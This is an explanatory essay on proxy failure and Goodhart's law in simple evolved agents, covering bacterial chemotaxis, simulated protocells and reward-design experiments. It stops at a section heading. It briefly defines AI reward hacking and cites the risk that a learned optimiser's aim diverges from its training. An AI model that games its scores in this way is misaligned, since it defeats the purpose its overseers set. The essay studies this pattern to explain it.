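# When simple evolved agents follow a proxy: locally sensed signals that stop tracking the goal

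## What does it mean for a simple agent to follow a proxy?

A proxy is a quantity that an agent, or a process such as natural selection, acts on in place of the goal it is meant to serve. Simple agents have to rely on proxies. A bacterium cannot count its future descendants, and a small robot has no sensor for its designer's purpose, so each responds to something it can detect, such as the concentration of a chemical, a taste, a light or a running score. Following the proxy works well as long as it rises and falls with the goal. When it stops doing so, the agent keeps following it and does worse at the goal, as when some bacteria swim towards chemicals that are useless to them.

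Researchers in several fields have their own names for this pattern. Economists speak of Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Biologists write about deceptive signals, and AI researchers about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its makers did not want. Very simple agents are good for studying the pattern because an observer can trace every step from what the agent senses to what happens to it.

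### Agents, rewards and selection

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its sensor is the part that takes in the information, such as a receptor protein on a cell or a camera on a robot. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. A policy can be as simple as "turn left if the smell is stronger on the left."

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the usual picture from AI theory, in which an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and repeats the cycle. The reward is a number that a reward function computes from the agent's states and actions, and learning changes the agent's policy to increase that number. This picture fits an animal less well than it fits a video game player, who sits outside the game, because an animal receives no such number from the world.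 Whatever plays the part of reward, such as a sweet taste, comes from the animal's own inherited chemistry.

Selection shaped that chemistry. Some variants leave more copies than others, and their traits become more common. In biology, and in simulations where creatures simply live, breed and die, fitness means success in leaving descendants. In an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that copies and mutates candidate designs, fitness means the score the program uses to pick parents. An experimenter writes the rule for that score, called the fitness function.

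### Three links that can break

Suppose an engineer wants simulated creatures that can keep themselves fed. She lets a population evolve, scoring each creature by how often its mouth touches a food pellet during a ten-minute trial. The pellets are sweet, and after many generations the creatures inherit a reward for sweetness. Each creature also learns during its life to head for a green lamp over the feeder. Touching pellets therefore stands in for being fed, sweetness for touching pellets, and the lamp for sweetness. Any of these three links can break while the others hold.

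Suppose an engineer wants a creature to eat, and scores it by how often it touches food pellets. If the creature taps one pellet over and over, it gets a top score but stays hungry, so the score no longer tracks her aim. The goal here belongs to the engineer, and we can ask her what she wanted.

If sweet pebbles are added to the arena, a creature that sucks on one collects plenty of inherited reward but no score, so reward no longer tracks score. The standard is now the score itself, whereas for a wild animal it would be reproductive success, which nobody wrote down. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general hazard that a search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find something that does its own optimising, and its aim may not quite match that of the search.

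If someone instead moves the lamp and leaves the pellets alone, the creature walks to the lamp and finds nothing sweet there. The cue no longer tracks the reward, so it fails by the creature's own reward, regardless of how it does by the engineer's standard or the scoring rule.

Wild organisms have no designer, so they have no link from aim to score. In an organism that does not learn, the other two links merge, and selection ties a cue directly to a behaviour. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe the same layering of proxies in animals and companies. Natural selection favours whatever passes on genetic material. Finding food and attracting a mate are proxies for that, and each is also a goal with its own proxies. Anyone who claims that a proxy has failed therefore has to specify the level.

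### Whose goal?

Natural selection has no intentions; it sorts variants through differences in birth and death. When a biologist calls nutrition the "goal" of a sweet tooth, the goal is a standard that the biologist applies. John and colleagues accept this openly. A peahen may choose mates as if to get the best possible chicks without representing that aim, and the researchers attribute the goal to her because it explains the findings efficiently. This practice is called teleonomic reasoning.

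Different observers can apply different standards to the same event. John and colleagues give the example of aspartame, an artificial sweetener that binds to the human sweetness receptor and has about 200 times the effect of ordinary sugars. This is a failure by the receptor's evolutionary standard, which is to pick out energy-dense sugars, but a success for someone on a diet, who buys the product for this reason. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on their paper, Pernu (2024) concludes more generally that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on the observer's wider view.

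That seems right, and less damaging than it sounds. The observer chooses the goal and how to measure it, but whether the proxy still tracks that goal is then a question of fact. The main danger is choosing the standard after seeing the behaviour, since almost anything an animal does will fall short of some goal. Reproductive success is hard to redefine in this way because one can count descendants, but an engineer's unspoken aim is easier to redefine, so it helps if she writes it down before the run.

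### Goodhart's law and four ways it comes true

Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The version most people quote today, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, omits the qualifier "tend to".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. In its basic set-up, a system can be in various states, each with a true value, G, and a reading on the proxy, M. Whoever chooses among the states sees only M and keeps those where M reaches some threshold, c, so a higher c means stricter selection. For a forager, the states are patches of ground, G is the energy in a patch and M is the strength of its smell.

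*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If smell equals energy plus a random error, the strongest-smelling patch probably ranks first partly because of a positive error. If energy and error follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a patch that smells 4 units above average will hold, on average, only 2 units more energy than usual. The forager gets less energy than the smell suggests, but it still does better with a strong smell than with a weak one. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact proxy.

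In the *extremal* form, selecting hard for a proxy leads the agent into a range where the proxy's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. This can happen because the agent's rule is too simple. Fruit might gain sugar as its smell strengthens, then gain it more slowly, then lose it to rot. A forager with the rule "stronger is better" does well among unripe fruit, where sugar rises almost linearly with smell, but badly among the most pungent. The relation can also change abruptly, so that smell and energy are related one way up to some level of smell and another way beyond it.

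In *causal* Goodhart, the chooser intervenes in a way that changes the proxy but not the goal. An animal that scratches at the soil releases trapped odour, so it senses a stronger smell even though there is no more food. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't improve anyone's learning. An animal that only chose among patches, without altering them, could not fail this way.

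In the *adversarial* form, a second party has a different goal. For example, a plant that smells of nectar but makes none can still get insects to carry its pollen. This requires no intent, because mutations that produce the smell spread when insects follow it. The plant's "goal" is only an observer's description of its lineage's reproductive success. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four forms often occur together, and a foraging insect could easily face several of them.

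### A forager that smells too many patches

To put numbers on the clean break, suppose a forager smells n patches and walks to the one with the strongest odour. In 99% of patches, the odour is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and the energy equals the odour. The other 1% are decoys, with odour 12 and energy 0. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, with G for energy and M for odour, G = M up to a reading of 10 and G = M − 12 above it. Across all patches, odour and energy have a correlation of about 0.92, so odour looks like an excellent guide.

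The chance that none of the n patches is a decoy is 0.99^n. In that case the forager gets the best of n ordinary patches, which averages 10n/(n + 1). If there is even one decoy, the forager goes to it and gets nothing. Its expected energy is therefore

0.99^n × 10n/(n + 1),

and its expected odour is the same amount plus 12 × (1 − 0.99^n).

| Patches smelled | Chance of no decoy | Expected odour | Expected energy |
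|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 5.07 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 90% | 9.37 | 8.22 |
| 50 | 61% | 10.67 | 5.93 |
| 200 | 13% | 11.73 | 1.33 |

Smelling ten patches is much better than smelling one. Smelling 200 is much worse, even though the reading at the forager's sensor has improved the whole way. The environment never changed: decoys did not spread and the smell of good patches did not fade. Only the search grew. (A change in the environment can also break a proxy, by a different route.)

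When decoys are rarer, adding patches helps up to a higher number, but beyond that it still hurts. If decoys make up a share d of all patches, going from n patches to n + 1 helps only while n + 1 is smaller than 1/√d. At 1% decoys, that limit is 10, and nine and ten patches do equally well. At one decoy in ten thousand, the best number is about 100.

This particular forager could easily solve the problem by ignoring any odour above 10. But the forager or its ancestors would have to discover that from experience, and an animal that smells one patch at a time loses only 0.05 units out of 5 to decoys. Selection for ignoring these odours would be weak until foragers already searched widely enough to need it.

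### Pressure on the proxy

The forager's search steered it towards decoys. John and colleagues build their general account around this kind of bias, which they call "proxy failure". The term covers any divergence between proxy and goal, not only a total breakdown. In their vocabulary, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. These terms fit the decoy example awkwardly, since the forager is the regulator and the patches are the agents. But an agent in this sense need not do anything, as long as it can acquire the proxy in more than one way.

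Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902. French officials, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats, then for rat tails when the corpses became a nuisance. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city, and some residents had begun breeding rats for the bounty.

They argue that this pressure arises when two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, so that producing more of it is rewarded or becomes more common. The system must also be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without furthering the goal. Some actions further only the goal, some only the proxy, and some both. The regulator's feedback is meant to encourage actions that further both, but it encourages anything that raises the proxy. Actions that raise only the proxy often take less effort, so they become more common, sometimes at the expense of actions that further the goal but don't raise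 the proxy.

This can happen without deliberate cheating, because random mutation will sooner or later produce an easier way to satisfy the proxy. John and colleagues give the example of the opossum *Didelphis virginiana*. In 1920, one observer counted 18 newborns reaching the pouch and competing for 13 teats. They interpret speed to the teat as the mother's test of quality, and suggest that the young have come to overinvest in strong forearms. The count establishes that there is a race, but not whether healthier young lose it.

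The decoy example meets both conditions, and the problem gets worse if the decoys can reproduce. Suppose they are plants and each visit helps them breed. If their share doubles to 2%, the expected energy of a forager that smells 50 patches falls from 5.93 to 3.57.

John and colleagues say that pressure does not guarantee failure. The proxy's cause may be so closely tied to the goal that no agent can fake the proxy. The regulator may keep demanding more of the proxy while it stays informative, as with a rising pass mark. Or the arrangement may collapse. Most important for living things, selection also acts on the regulator. Foragers that fall for too many decoys leave fewer young, which limits how unreliable smell can become as a sign of food.

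The argument for a universal pressure is plausible and has many examples. But its central step, that greater causal complexity makes proxy and goal less likely to peak together, is a hypothesis that its proponents say "remains to be rigorously tested". They also say it is unclear what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like. A collection of failures also can't show how often proxies hold up under pressure, because people seldom name or write papers about proxies that keep working.

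### When the goal has to fall

A proxy can diverge from the goal without doing harm. When the two differ only by plain noise, the proxy rises faster than the goal, but the goal still rises. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth grants that proxies are useful and asks when maximising one does harm. That depends partly on the kind of proxy. It may leave out some of what matters, like a taste for sugar in an animal that also needs protein. It may include the right things but weigh them wrongly. Or it may track something else that merely correlates with the goal, as smell does with energy.

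Neth focuses on proxies that leave out part of the goal, using a 2020 model by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another. Maximizing the proxy therefore drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on those features could have raised the proxy instead.

One of Neth's numerical examples can be applied to diet. An animal eats x units of sugar and y of protein, for a benefit of x + y, and its budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The best diet has about 3.32 units of each, for a benefit of 6.64. An animal that tastes only sugar ends up with 4.25 units of sugar and no protein, for a benefit of 4.25. If it began with 3 units of each, its benefit may first have risen from 6 to about 6.58, while the budget still had room for extra sugar, before falling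 to 4.25. If it began with 2 units of each, it ends up slightly better off, with a benefit of 4.25 instead of 4.

Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, requires that some feature missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When both hold, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing would have. The animal that starts with 3 units of each meets the condition, but the one that starts with 2 does not.

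Actual Balance suits biology better than compactness, the condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed. Compactness requires the feasible states above any given level of value to form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower limits on the features. Neth shows that this fails for every goal with a lower bound, such as a count of descendants, which cannot go below zero. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, which a count of descendants provides. Neither condition determines how soon the harm arrives, because the theorem describes only where maximisation ends up. An animal with a taste for sugar alone might therefore do well for a long time before the missing protein harmed it.

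## What goes wrong when a bacterium senses a chemical and not its food value?

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut, swims towards certain sugars and amino acids. Most of these are food, so a cell that follows them usually ends up better fed. But the food value of a chemical depends on what the cell's metabolism can do with it, while the best-studied sensors of *E. coli* respond to whether particular kinds of molecules are binding to receptors on its surface. Researchers measure how well the cell does by its nourishment or, in simulations, its survival, both of which are proxies for reproductive success. Swimming towards the wrong chemical wastes resources, since swimming takes up several percent of a cell's protein and energy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020).

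### Two ways to end up near a chemical

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base turn counterclockwise, the filaments wind together into a propeller and the cell moves forward in a fairly straight "run". When the motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, which turns it in a new direction. The cell can't steer towards a target and can only adjust how soon it next tumbles.

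A bacterium compares the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment ago. Goldstein and Soyer (2008) summarise the chemistry in *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*. The receptors control an enzyme, CheA, which activates a protein, CheY, and activated CheY binds to the motors and makes a tumble more likely. An attractant suppresses this chain, so the cell keeps running. Other proteins then readjust the receptors until the cell tumbles at its usual rate again, whatever the concentration. This resetting, called adaptation, works as a short memory, because only a change from the recent concentration alters the rate of tumbling. Runs towards higher concentrations of attractant therefore last longer, and the cell drifts up the gradient. Movement guided by a chemical is called chemotaxis.

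The memory has to be short because a cell this small cannot swim straight for long. Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce measurements that Berg and Brown published in 1972. Berg and Brown calculated that random jostling turns a sphere two micrometres across by about 29 degrees in one second and about 58 degrees in four, since the drift grows with the square root of time. One normal cell they tracked made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, the longest lasting 3.57 seconds. A mutant that could not follow chemicals made a single run for the whole 7.2 seconds of its track.

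Other bacteria don't make the comparison. In selective stopping, a cell wanders until the concentration is high and then stays there by tumbling in place. This reverses the response of *E. coli*, which tumbles less as an attractant increases. The bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* shows the reversed response when it grows with oxygen, and still gathers where the attractant is.

Goldstein and Soyer explain why with a short calculation. Let B₁ and B₂ be the numbers of cells in two places, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that a cell there tumbles at any given step instead of swimming. Once the population has settled, as many cells swim from the first place to the second as swim back. If a swimming cell is equally likely to make the trip either way, then

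B₁(1 − p₁) = B₂(1 − p₂).

If cells tumble on 90% of steps in a rich spot and 50% in a poor one, the rich spot ends up with five times as many cells, even though no cell compares one moment with another.

### Adler's capillary tubes

Before 1969, many biologists believed that bacteria sense the energy they get from a chemical. If they had been right, the signal would have tracked food value closely. The biochemist Julius Adler tested the idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969). He filled a tube 0.2 millimetres wide with a solution of one chemical, pushed it into a suspension of swimming *E. coli* and waited an hour. Then he counted the cells inside by growing them into colonies. About 3,000 cells wandered into a tube even when it held no attractant, so he subtracted that number from every count. For glucose, extra cells began to appear at about 4 × 10⁻⁷ moles per litre.

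Some good foods did not attract *E. coli*. It can live on glycerol as its only source of carbon and energy, yet it did not swim to glycerol. The cells also oxidised pyruvate readily but did not swim to it. The pyruvate result is stronger evidence because the cell makes pyruvate from serine, a strong attractant. If the cell were sensing the energy it gets from serine, or some product of serine's breakdown, pyruvate should have attracted it too. Adler also ruled out that these foods were disabling the response, since cells still swam to known attractants when the foods were present.

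Adler then tested the opposite case, a chemical that attracts the cell but does not feed it. One mutant strain lacked the activity of three enzymes needed to use galactose, and another had lost the genes for all three. Both swam strongly towards galactose. Normal cells responded most at a somewhat higher concentration, perhaps because they altered the gradient by eating the sugar. Normal cells also swam towards analogues, chemicals similar in structure to an attractant, even when they could hardly metabolise them. Adler concluded that extensive metabolism is "neither required, nor sufficient" for attraction, and that the cells detect the attractants themselves.

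A bacterium does not even identify the molecule perfectly. Succinate and some related compounds attracted a few cells, and Adler suggested that these compounds resemble the amino acid aspartate closely enough for the aspartate receptor to respond slightly.

Mutations can also stop a bacterium from seeking food without impairing its ability to use it. In 1967 Armstrong, Adler and Dahl isolated 40 mutants that swam vigorously but did not follow chemicals. The one they studied most closely consumed serine and grew at a normal rate. A cell in a well-stocked laboratory dish can therefore stop following the proxy with little harm, because it doesn't have to find its food.

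These experiments are strong evidence about what the cell senses, but much weaker evidence about how often wild cells make mistakes. The galactose mutants swam toward a sugar they could not use because they lacked enzymes that normal cells have. For ordinary *E. coli*, galactose is food, so the signal still tracks food value. Normal cells do fail with glycerol, a food they can use but do not swim toward. Because Adler counted cells in tubes rather than descendants, his results do not show how much either mistake reduces reproduction.

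### Cells that respond to their own metabolism

*Azospirillum brasilense*, a bacterium that lives around plant roots, behaves much more like the cell that biologists imagined before Adler. It ignores analogues of its attractants that it cannot metabolise. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) cites a finding by Alexandre, Greer and Zhulin (2000) that seeking energy is this species' dominant behaviour. *R. sphaeroides* also has to metabolise certain sugars before it swims towards them.

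Later work showed that metabolism does play some part in where *E. coli* goes. In 1997 Zhulin and colleagues found it moving towards glycerol, which had drawn no cells into Adler's tubes. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, points to evidence that two of its receptor proteins, Aer and Tsr, sense the energy level inside the cell. Tsr is also the receptor for serine, so a single protein responds to both. The two glycerol results need not contradict each other, since a count after an hour in a narrow tube can miss a response that another method detects. The later work also doesn't overturn what Adler saw in the galactose mutants.

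Researchers distinguish these cases by name. In *metabolism-independent* chemotaxis, the cell responds to a chemical through a receptor, whatever happens to the chemical afterwards. In *metabolism-dependent* chemotaxis, the response depends on what the chemical does to the cell's metabolism, and the signal may still travel through the usual receptors and proteins. *Metabolism-based* chemotaxis is the simplest version, in which a product of metabolism acts on the swimming machinery directly. (Egbert's 2013 paper uses the last two terms more or less interchangeably.)

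Fumarate, a compound that cells produce as they break down food, might provide such a direct link. It acts on the switch of the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely. Strains of *E. coli* that have lost most of the normal signalling proteins still show limited chemotaxis, and Goldstein and Soyer propose that fumarate is responsible. Adler found that bacteria are barely attracted to fumarate outside the cell, but if Goldstein and Soyer are right, the fumarate inside helps them stop where the food is. In 2010 Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo described this hypothesis as not yet tested experimentally.

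### Which response evolves easily?

A direct link from metabolism to motor is more plausible if evolution can find that kind of response easily. Goldstein and Soyer explored this by evolving simulated bacteria. Each generation of 1,000 started at one point on a 100 × 100 grid with wrap-around edges and a fixed source of stimulus at its centre. Each bacterium had two to five proteins, which did not interact at first. One served as the receptor, and another could trigger a tumble. After 5,000 time steps, the program repeatedly picked five bacteria at random and copied the one that had accumulated the most stimulus. On average, one copy in ten had a mutation that changed how strongly two proteins affected each other or one affected itself.

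No individual bacterium learned, but their descendants evolved to gather quickly at the source. For every number of proteins, with five runs each, the dominant solution was to tumble more where the stimulus was strong, without adapting to it. Two proteins were enough for this, so Goldstein and Soyer suspect that a single by-product of metabolism could produce the same behaviour without any signalling proteins.

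They also started five runs with bacteria that already had a pathway like that of *E. coli*, and each time evolution replaced it with selective stopping. So comparing the present with the past worked worse under these conditions, and was not just too hard to evolve. When they made the stimulus fluctuate or harder to find, more complicated responses appeared. Some bacteria tumbled less as the stimulus rose, and one pathway adapted perfectly over a narrow range of background levels. None adapted over the wide range that *E. coli* can handle.

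Goldstein and Soyer caution that they left out features of real cells that may matter, such as chemical modification of receptors, and that their result does not mean selective stopping is generally the better strategy. Soyer and Goldstein (2011), in *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis*, later narrowed the claim, reporting that responding to the absolute level of an attractant produces substantial chemotaxis when the cell's sensitivity is low and it spends much of its time tumbling.

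The simulation is also limited as evidence about proxies. It selected bacteria by how much stimulus they encountered, so the stimulus was always useful. The runs are therefore evidence about how a cell comes to follow a signal efficiently, but they don't test what happens when the signal no longer indicates food.

### A simulated cell without receptors

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo studied that problem with a simulated protocell, a cell reduced to a few chemical reactions. Its metabolism is autocatalytic, meaning that it uses a catalyst to turn resources from the surroundings into more of the same catalyst. Selective stopping in this cell depends on the metabolism instead of a receptor, because the probability of tumbling is proportional to the catalyst's concentration. The cell therefore tumbles in place in good spots, where the catalyst builds up, and keeps moving in poor ones, where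 it runs low.

The researchers put such cells into a 200-unit arena and changed the chemistry from one experiment to the next. In the first, the cells gathered around resources they could metabolise. In the second, having plenty of resources nearby inhibited their movement towards other resources, as one would expect if cells respond to how well they are already doing.

In the third experiment, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stopped the cells from moving towards it, though they still responded to the other. Their attraction to a chemical therefore depended on metabolizing it, unlike that of Adler's galactose mutants, which kept swimming towards a sugar they could not use.

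In the fourth experiment, a chemical that interfered with the metabolism repelled the cells, even though they had no receptor for it. Neither the cells nor their ancestors needed to have met the chemical before, whereas cells that rely on receptors would have to evolve a sensor for each new poison. In the fifth experiment, the cells met a compound that their metabolism could incorporate, and cells with different pasts then behaved differently in the same surroundings. Alexandre and Zhulin had reported a similar dependence on history in real bacteria.

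In the sixth, the cells faced several influences at once, including two resources that varied along different axes of the arena. They collected where the combined effect of these influences could sustain their metabolism. The cluster was lopsided because a high concentration of one resource mattered more than a high concentration of the other. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo illustrate the advantage with two imaginary compounds that are toxic alone but nourishing together. A cell that responds to its metabolism would avoid either compound by itself and approach the mixture. A receptor-based cell would have to evolve considerable special machinery to do the same.

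These results follow fairly directly from the design, because tumbling depends on the catalyst and anything that changes the amount of catalyst must change where the cell goes. The researchers present the model as a proof of concept. They note that it leaves out the energy used in moving and any difference in speed between metabolism and behaviour, and that they haven't checked whether the results hold for other parameters. The catalyst is also still a proxy, since a substance that raised the catalyst's concentration now and damaged the cell an hour later would attract the cell just as food does.

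In *Behavioral metabolution* (2012), the same three researchers examined how such a cell could affect evolution. They simulated a protocell that encounters a compound that enables a new metabolic pathway. If the new reaction benefits the metabolism, the cell immediately starts to stay near the compound, without a mutation in any sensor. It then spends more time where the pathway works, which makes the pathway more likely to persist. In another simulation, adding one reactant changed the behaviour from selective stopping to gradient climbing. The researchers suggest that this interaction between metabolism and behaviour may have mattered in early life, before cells had specialised receptors. The simulations show that this is possible, but they are not evidence that it happened.

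### When sensing the metabolism fails as well

It would be natural to conclude that a cell should always sense its metabolism and forget about its surroundings. Egbert tested that in 2013 with an even simpler model, which has only two quantities: F, the concentration of food around the cell, and A, the concentration of metabolic products inside it. With his choice of constants, A changes at the rate

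−0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A.

The middle term is growth, which needs both food and existing metabolism. The first term is the growth reaction in reverse, and the last is decay. The cell starves if A falls to 0 and bursts if A reaches 8.

A therefore increases only while F exceeds 0.15A + 2/A. A cell with A at 4 needs food above 1.1 to grow, but a starved cell with A at 1 needs more than 2.15. Any cell that stays at a food level above 1.45 either starves or eventually bursts, so the starved cell has to visit a concentration that would kill it if it remained there. No single level of food is right for every cell, even though all of F is real food rather than decoys.

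Egbert compared four rules for seeking or leaving food. Under the first, the cell senses only its surroundings and moves toward a fixed food level of 1.12. Under the second, it senses only A and seeks food whenever A is below 4. Under the third, it seeks food when A is falling and leaves it when A is rising. Under the fourth, it switches between rules. The table shows how well each rule worked from two of his starting points, both with a cell low on metabolic products.

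| Rule | Starved cell, little food nearby | Starved cell, plenty of food nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Sense food level only | Seeks food, but too slowly; starves | Moves away from the food it needs; starves |
| Sense A only | Survives | Stays with the food too long; bursts |
| Sense change in A | Survives, but in an unstable balance | Survives, but in an unstable balance |
| Switch between rules | Survives safely | Survives safely |

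In the right-hand column, the first two rules fail in opposite ways. The cell that senses only food finds more than its target level and leaves, even though it needed the surplus in its current condition. The cell that senses only A correctly seeks more food, but it continues until A approaches 4, when there is too much food around it to get away in time. Its metabolism accurately reflects how it is doing, but with a delay. When Egbert placed simulated cells along a gradient, those that sensed only A repeatedly overshot the best position and turned back.

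The third rule does better because the rate of change in A depends on both A and F, so the cell gets some information about each. But the rule steers the cell toward places where A stays constant. A starved cell can therefore settle where it stops declining but doesn't recover, and a small disturbance may then kill it.

Egbert's switch deals with this by making the cell respond mostly to A's rate of change when A is low, and mostly to the food around it when A is high. The tuned target for a hungry cell is now a rise in A of about 0.29 per unit of time, which helps explain why the switch works. A keeps rising until the food-sensing rule takes over and holds it near the middle of the safe range.

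Over 65,536 starting conditions, cells using the switch survived the most, followed by those using the rule for changes in A, the rule for food level, and the rule for A alone. So in this model a cell with only one simple sense does better sensing its surroundings than its internal state, though Egbert notes that other constants might reverse that order. The switch had six adjustable parameters and the other rules had two each, but this does not account for its lead, because he had searched the two-parameter rules thoroughly and none of them could cover every case.

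A more serious reservation is that Egbert himself added the rule that a cell bursts when A exceeds an upper limit, and he grants that death by overfeeding may be rare or absent in modern bacteria. Without that rule, the best policy would be to seek as much food as possible, and most of the puzzle would disappear. Some real bacteria do face limits in both directions, however. *A. brasilense*, for example, avoids both too little oxygen and too much. Real receptors also have an advantage that hardly shows in the model, because they can detect traces of a chemical that are too faint to affect the metabolism but still enough to guide the cell towards more.

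*E. coli* and *R. sphaeroides* both seem to use the two kinds of sensing together, but when Egbert wrote, nobody had established how they combine them. To find out, he proposed starving some bacteria, overfeeding others, and putting both groups on the same food gradient. If the bacteria respond only to their surroundings, the two groups should move in the same way. If metabolism also affects their movement, their distributions should differ.

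## Why would evolution build in a proxy and not the goal itself?

The bacteria in the last section cannot sense their own reproductive success, so their swimming has to depend on something else. Animals that learn are harder to explain, because some can sense a result much closer to reproductive success. A bird, for example, can detect that an egg has hatched, so selection could in principle have given it a single inherited reward, for hatchlings, and left it to learn everything else, including what to eat. Yet young animals already find some tastes, play and exploration rewarding.

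The usual explanation is that reproduction comes too late and too rarely for an individual to learn much from it. A bird that first breeds at two has already made thousands of choices about where to feed and drink, and it can learn little from one hatchling about which of them helped. It can't learn at all from a fatal mistake, such as going too long without water. But its ancestors faced the same problem over many generations, and those that liked drinking left more descendants. A bird can therefore be born with a taste that reflects a pattern that takes many lifetimes to show up.

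*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives a parallel from chess. A program that gets feedback only for winning and losing has very little to learn from, so its designer might add a reward for taking the opponent's queen, which happens sooner, even though the designer only cares about winning. The risk is that the program can take the queen and still lose the game.

Animals can learn nearer rewards, as a dog learns to like the sound of its food bowl, but at least some seem to be inherited. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, review evidence that the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of motivation can't account for curiosity. Hull thought that all motivation came either from bodily needs such as hunger or from learned associations with them. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food,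 and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. A learned reward also loses its appeal if food or some other basic reward stops following it, while exploration stays appealing without one.

### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the argument into a definition. It starts with a particular agent, A, including its way of learning and its limitations, and a range of environments that it might be born into. A fitness function, F, gives a score to the agent's whole life history, h. The optimal reward function, r*, is the one whose learners achieve the highest expected fitness:

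r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the life that results when agent A learns from reward r in a random environment from the range, and E stands for the average over such lives. The agent itself tries to maximise r and never F. Fitness only determines which reward functions do well.

One candidate is the *fitness-based* reward, which is given exactly when fitness increases, for example one unit for each child born. Because the optimal reward is the best of the candidates, by definition it produces at least as much expected fitness as the fitness-based one. The open question is whether some other reward does strictly better. If so, selection would favour agents that pursue something other than fitness.

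Under this definition, the best reward depends on the agent as well as its environment. An agent with a longer life or a better memory may do best with a different reward, even in the same environment.

### Hungry and thirsty

To test the idea, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal in a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four 3 × 3 rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner of the grid has food and another has water. These locations stay fixed during a life but vary between lives. The animal can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds a point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but eating fails while the animal is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

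The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus a slightly discounted copy of the highest estimate for the new situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Each update reaches back only one step, so the value of a meal spreads slowly along the route from the food to the water.

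In this experiment, a reward function gives a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. They judged each reward function at the learning rate and the rate of random actions that suited it best, from a coarse range of settings. Many of the rewards led to more fitness than the best fitness-based one. The most successful had these values:

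| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Thirst therefore lowers a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. It looks odd that a fed agent gets a higher reward when thirsty, but agents were so rarely fed that the researchers ignored both fed states when they calculated the penalty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties improved it.

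Even among rewards that ignored thirst, the exact values affected how well agents did. Agents did very badly if they got a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise. The researchers think this is probably because an agent's estimates of how good each action is all start near zero. If being hungry gives a small negative reward, the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how quickly an agent finds a good one.

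Relief from thirst is a useful proxy when it has a low weight in the reward function, but too much weight makes it harmful. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that their agents were thirsty far less often than the best agents but ate too seldom.

A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent gets 1 for each step on which it is fed, w for each step on which it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. If it alternates between water and food, it might be fed on 10% of steps and hungry but not thirsty on 40%, for an average reward of 0.1 + 0.4w per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it gets close to w per step. Staying gives more reward once w exceeds 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A smaller w can speed up learning without making staying the better choice, but with a larger w, an agent that learns well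 will stop eating. The best penalty in the experiment, 0.04, was also small next to the reward of 0.5 or 1.0 for being fed.

The agent at the water does very well by its own inherited reward but fails by the fitness score, which stands in here for reproductive success. Singh and colleagues designed a world in which thirst prevents eating, so it isn't surprising that some reward for water helped. The narrow range of strengths that helped is more informative, because it means selection would have to get the strength of the reward right as well as its direction.

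The best inherited reward function reflects the fact that drinking makes eating possible, which is true in every environment. It can't specify where the food and water are, because their locations differ between lives, so each agent has to learn them. One agent, for example, learned to walk up and down the corridor between the two corners.

### Opening boxes that have no food in them

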